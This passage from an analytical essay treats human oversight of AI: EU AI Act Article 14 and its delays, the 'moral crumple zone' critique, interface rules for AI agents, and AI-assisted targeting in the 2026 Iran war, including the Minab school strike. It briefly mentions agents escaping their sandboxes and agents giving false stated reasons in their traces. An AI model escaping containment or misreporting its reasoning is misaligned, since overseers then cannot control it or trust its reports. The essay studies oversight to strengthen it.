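| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knowledge, observation | What share of faults the overseer should catch |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | Knowledge | Whether awareness changes what the overseer does |
| Interpret the output correctly | Observation | How long the overseer has for each case |
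| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Control, intervention | Whether the overseer's employer will tolerate a refusal |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Intervention | How the overseer will know when to stop it |

These duties cover more than ways to intervene, which were mostly what the agents Passi and Singh observed offered. The duty about automation bias is probably the weakest, because a company might meet it with a warning in the manual, and warnings don't do much. In the experiment with hidden defects in code, participants received a warning about the tests and still failed to fix most of the defects.

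A stop button is also a crude way to intervene. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes a car that parks itself. If small children approach, the driver should be able to pause the car and let it resume once they have passed. If the car is about to roll over tree roots, the driver might take the wheel for a moment or tell it to keep a greater distance this time. The same applies to software that makes decisions. When a program predicts that a pump will fail, the plant's operator might keep a spare ready and ignore the warning to find out how reliable the predictions are. Such experiments give operators knowledge as well as control. Herrmann adds that people who have to intervene routinely should replace or reconfigure the system instead.

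Even a very good interface cannot provide everything an overseer needs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that overseers also need self-control and fitting intentions. An exhausted reviewer may understand the system and have the power to stop it, but be unable to concentrate. A reviewer whose pay depends on the number of cases closed may not want to look closely. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designers could help by making the work more satisfying, but the employer decides shift lengths and what earns a bonus. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that another part of the Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. The Act does not limit how many cases each overseer may handle.

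Article 14's most specific rule covers recognising people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the rule would be disproportionate under European or national law, even though a false match can do great harm in their work.

### When the duties apply

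Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. Its duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Without standards, a company has little guidance on how to show that its overseers are effective.

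Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. A company that puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Since companies update software often, the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to describe their updates as minor. The European Union also relaxed the requirement that organisations ensure their staff understand AI well enough. Organisations now have to take measures to support that understanding.

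Most coding and browser agents will probably fall outside Article 14. The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended use, and tidying a folder or building a shop's booking page is not a high-risk use.

### When the overseer takes the blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. In a 2022 article, Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what such policies ask of them. An agency can then buy a flawed system, assign an official to oversee it and present it as safe and legitimate, even though the oversight has not made it better. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and that the public then be able to review both.

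The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried that the official could take the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers. Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples was the crash of Air France 447, where much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' mistakes, although the instruments and the training had also contributed.

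A 2018 crash in Arizona is an even clearer case. An Uber self-driving test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been streaming a television programme on a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault, but Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drove itself, the kind of task Bainbridge had warned about in 1983.

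Passi and Singh see the same risk for people who use AI agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before important actions and they could interrupt it. If a user approved an action that turned out to be harmful, the user would look responsible, even if the agent's request for permission had given no sign of danger.

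Overseers without real power may not feel responsible themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, than those who had one. If an organisation appoints a powerless overseer, others may therefore hold that person responsible for harm they felt little able to prevent.

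Defenders of oversight rules can reasonably reply that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee a system "effectively", so a regulator could decide that a system fails the test if trained overseers rarely catch its errors. On that reading, the law already requires the evidence that Green wants. Even officials who are poor at finding errors in general can use their power to override a system to help people whose circumstances it does not take into account. The doctor in the earlier example, for instance, knew that a patient had stopped taking their tablets.

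*Human-controllable AI* argues that clear duties make responsibility easier to assign, because a person can show that they met theirs. This could protect an overseer, but only if somebody has kept a record of what the screen showed and how long the overseer had to respond. Passi and Singh want organisations that use agents to have a right to such records and to an independent review after an incident. Green's objection remains strong against any rule that an organisation can satisfy just by having a person present, but is much weaker against one that requires proof that the person can do the job.

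### Regulating the agent's screen

Lawmakers could also regulate agents' interfaces directly, as they do when they require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agents and related tools and found six features that a law could require.

| Feature | What it gives the user | Main difficulty |
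|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step record of the work | The stated reasons may be false, and too much detail overwhelms people |
| Control transfer | A way to pause the agent or take over | Some actions may be half finished |
| Watch mode | An agent that works on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, only under supervision | People can sit at the screen without paying attention |
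| Custom rules | A say in which actions need approval | Rules can be ambiguous, and the agent may nudge people to approve |
| Editable memory | A way to correct or delete what the agent has stored about them | Companies can hide it deep in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in a sealed-off environment, and whether the seal is intact | A poor measure could give false reassurance |

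Feng and colleagues recommend starting with features that companies have little reason to provide. Many agents already display their reasoning because users like it, but few show whether the sandbox is still secure. The evidence on traces supports this recommendation. A law that made every agent show its steps would mostly require what companies already do, and participants in the Magentic-UI studies accepted many wrong answers even though they could see the steps. A warning that an agent has escaped its sandbox would give users information they could not easily work out themselves, and the right response would be obvious.

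The proposal's advantage is that an inspector can check whether a button exists and works, but it is much harder to check whether the button helps. European privacy law led millions of websites to show consent banners, which most people have learned to click away. Drawing on this experience, Feng and colleagues want regulators to test how features affect users and to prepare independent evaluators who can confirm that a feature behaves as it should.

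### Human judgement over the use of force

The AI Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use only for military purposes. Diplomats have discussed human control of weapons separately since 2014, mostly under the name "meaningful human control", a term the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. *Human-controllable AI* notes that countries broadly agree on the ideal but have no common definition of it, and that the United States objects to the term as subjective and vague.

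The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is no more exact than "meaningful". The directive also does not require a person in the loop, since commanders could exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets.

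The directive is more specific about the interface, which must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This approval requirement goes further than Article 14 because officials can refuse a weapon before anyone has to supervise it.

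These rules address a weapon that might act without a person's decision. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a person approved the strikes, but software did much of the preparation. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested how to attack and with which munitions. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that users plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which shortens hours or days of work to minutes.

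By the standards of direct manipulation, Maven has a good interface. It narrows the gulf of execution by letting a planner turn an intention into a strike plan very quickly. It narrows the gulf of evaluation only if it also helps the planner check that the target is what they think it is. It is unclear how far the directive's requirements apply to Maven, since it is planning software and does not fire anything itself.

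### How long is there for each target?

Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. If one team had reviewed them all in turn without a break, it would have had 86 seconds for each. Several teams can work at once, so the time a reviewer has for one target is

*t* = *Sh* / (*nk*)

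where *S* is the number of reviewers, *h* the time each of them works, *n* the number of targets and *k* the number of people who must review each one. The staff numbers in the table are assumptions. It also assumes 1,000 targets and 12-hour shifts spent on nothing else.

| Reviewers | One person reviews each target | Two people review each target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 18 minutes |
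| 200 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |

The speed of the strikes therefore does not prove that people had no time to think. Analysts had probably studied many of the targets long before the war. But the table may overstate the time reviewers had, because it leaves out any proposed targets they rejected. By the end of the first month the total had reached 13,000, or about 430 a day, so the same staff would have had more than twice as long for each target as on the first day.

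Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military success. Maven could help them hit more targets but did not assess whether doing so would win the war.

### The school in Minab

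On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed about 120 children, according to The Decoder. Estimates of the total death toll range from about 150 (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*) to 180 (Particle.news, *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*).

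The accounts largely agree that the information was outdated. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports that satellite images show a wall between them by 2016, and that the school had its own website. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says the note never reached the strike's planners because the computer systems holding the information were not connected. A military database still listed the building as a military site.

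Reports dispute the role of AI. The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Neither account shows that Claude or Maven proposed the school. According to Particle.news, Admiral Brad Cooper said that American forces used advanced AI tools to help choose targets and that people approved the strike.

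Semafor's sources blame people, not AI. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary in a strongly partisan newsletter, the review found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, omits the other three causes. By November, Palantir was promoting its products' value for protecting civilians, as TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes.

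These explanations conflict less than they seem to. Software that processes an old record exactly as designed can still help people bomb a school. If commanders relied on it instead of the checks analysts used to make, that was both overreliance on AI and a human decision. Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell how much each cause mattered. The government had not published them or directly accepted blame when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections.

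If Cooper is right, a person was in the loop for the strike but may have had no way to see the mistake. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent satellite images with older ones. That comparison would have shown the new walls and the separate entrance. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. That is true, but a wrong record can look just like a right one. A display could help by showing the date of the latest image and when somebody last confirmed what the building was for. It could also be designed not to present a target as ready if that information was several years old.

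### What rules can add to good design

Designers might well add such a date without a law, since it costs little and their customers do not want to hit schools. Rules are most useful for requiring things that make a product slower or more expensive to use, because designers are much less likely to insist on those themselves.

One thing reviewers need is time. A planner who sees that an image is seven years old needs long enough to order a new one and look at it. Staff numbers largely determine how much time there is, so a rule could limit the number of cases per reviewer, much as European law limits how long lorry drivers may drive. The cost need not be prohibitive. If two people each spent an hour on every target, reviewing 1,000 targets a day would take about 167 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. But two reviewers who consult the same outdated database will probably make the same mistake, so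 the rule should also require them to use separate sources.

Reviewers also need the authority to reject recommendations. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reject a system's output, but that ability is of little use to people who expect to lose their jobs for using it. A rule could protect reviewers who reject recommendations in good faith and require managers to record their reasons for overruling them. It should not set a target for rejections, because reviewers could meet the target by rejecting good recommendations.

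The most valuable rule would require organisations to test whether their oversight works. Before an organisation could count human review as a safeguard, it would have to plant known errors among realistic cases, under normal workloads, and report how many its reviewers caught. If the law required reviewers to catch 80 percent, they would have to find 16 of 20 planted errors. Reviewers who did no better than Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, would catch about three on average, so even a small trial would expose the problem. A military exercise could include a school that an old database lists as a barracks, to see whether anyone asks for a recent image. If reviewers failed, the organisation would have to give them more time or better information, find another safeguard, or not use the system.

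Such tests would answer much of Green's criticism, but only if someone independent can see the results. Under the AI Act, outside authorities will be able to demand evidence and impose fines. The Pentagon, by contrast, has been investigating its own strike, and more than seven months later it still planned to withhold its report.

Rules that slow people down are also easier to justify in a market than in a war. The AI Act binds every company that sells high-risk systems in Europe, so a careful company does not lose customers there to a careless one. Directive 3000.09 binds only one side in a battle, and a crew defending a ship against incoming missiles may have seconds to respond. Commanders can often wait for a new photograph of a fixed target such as a building, which will usually still be there the next day, though they might lose some surprise.
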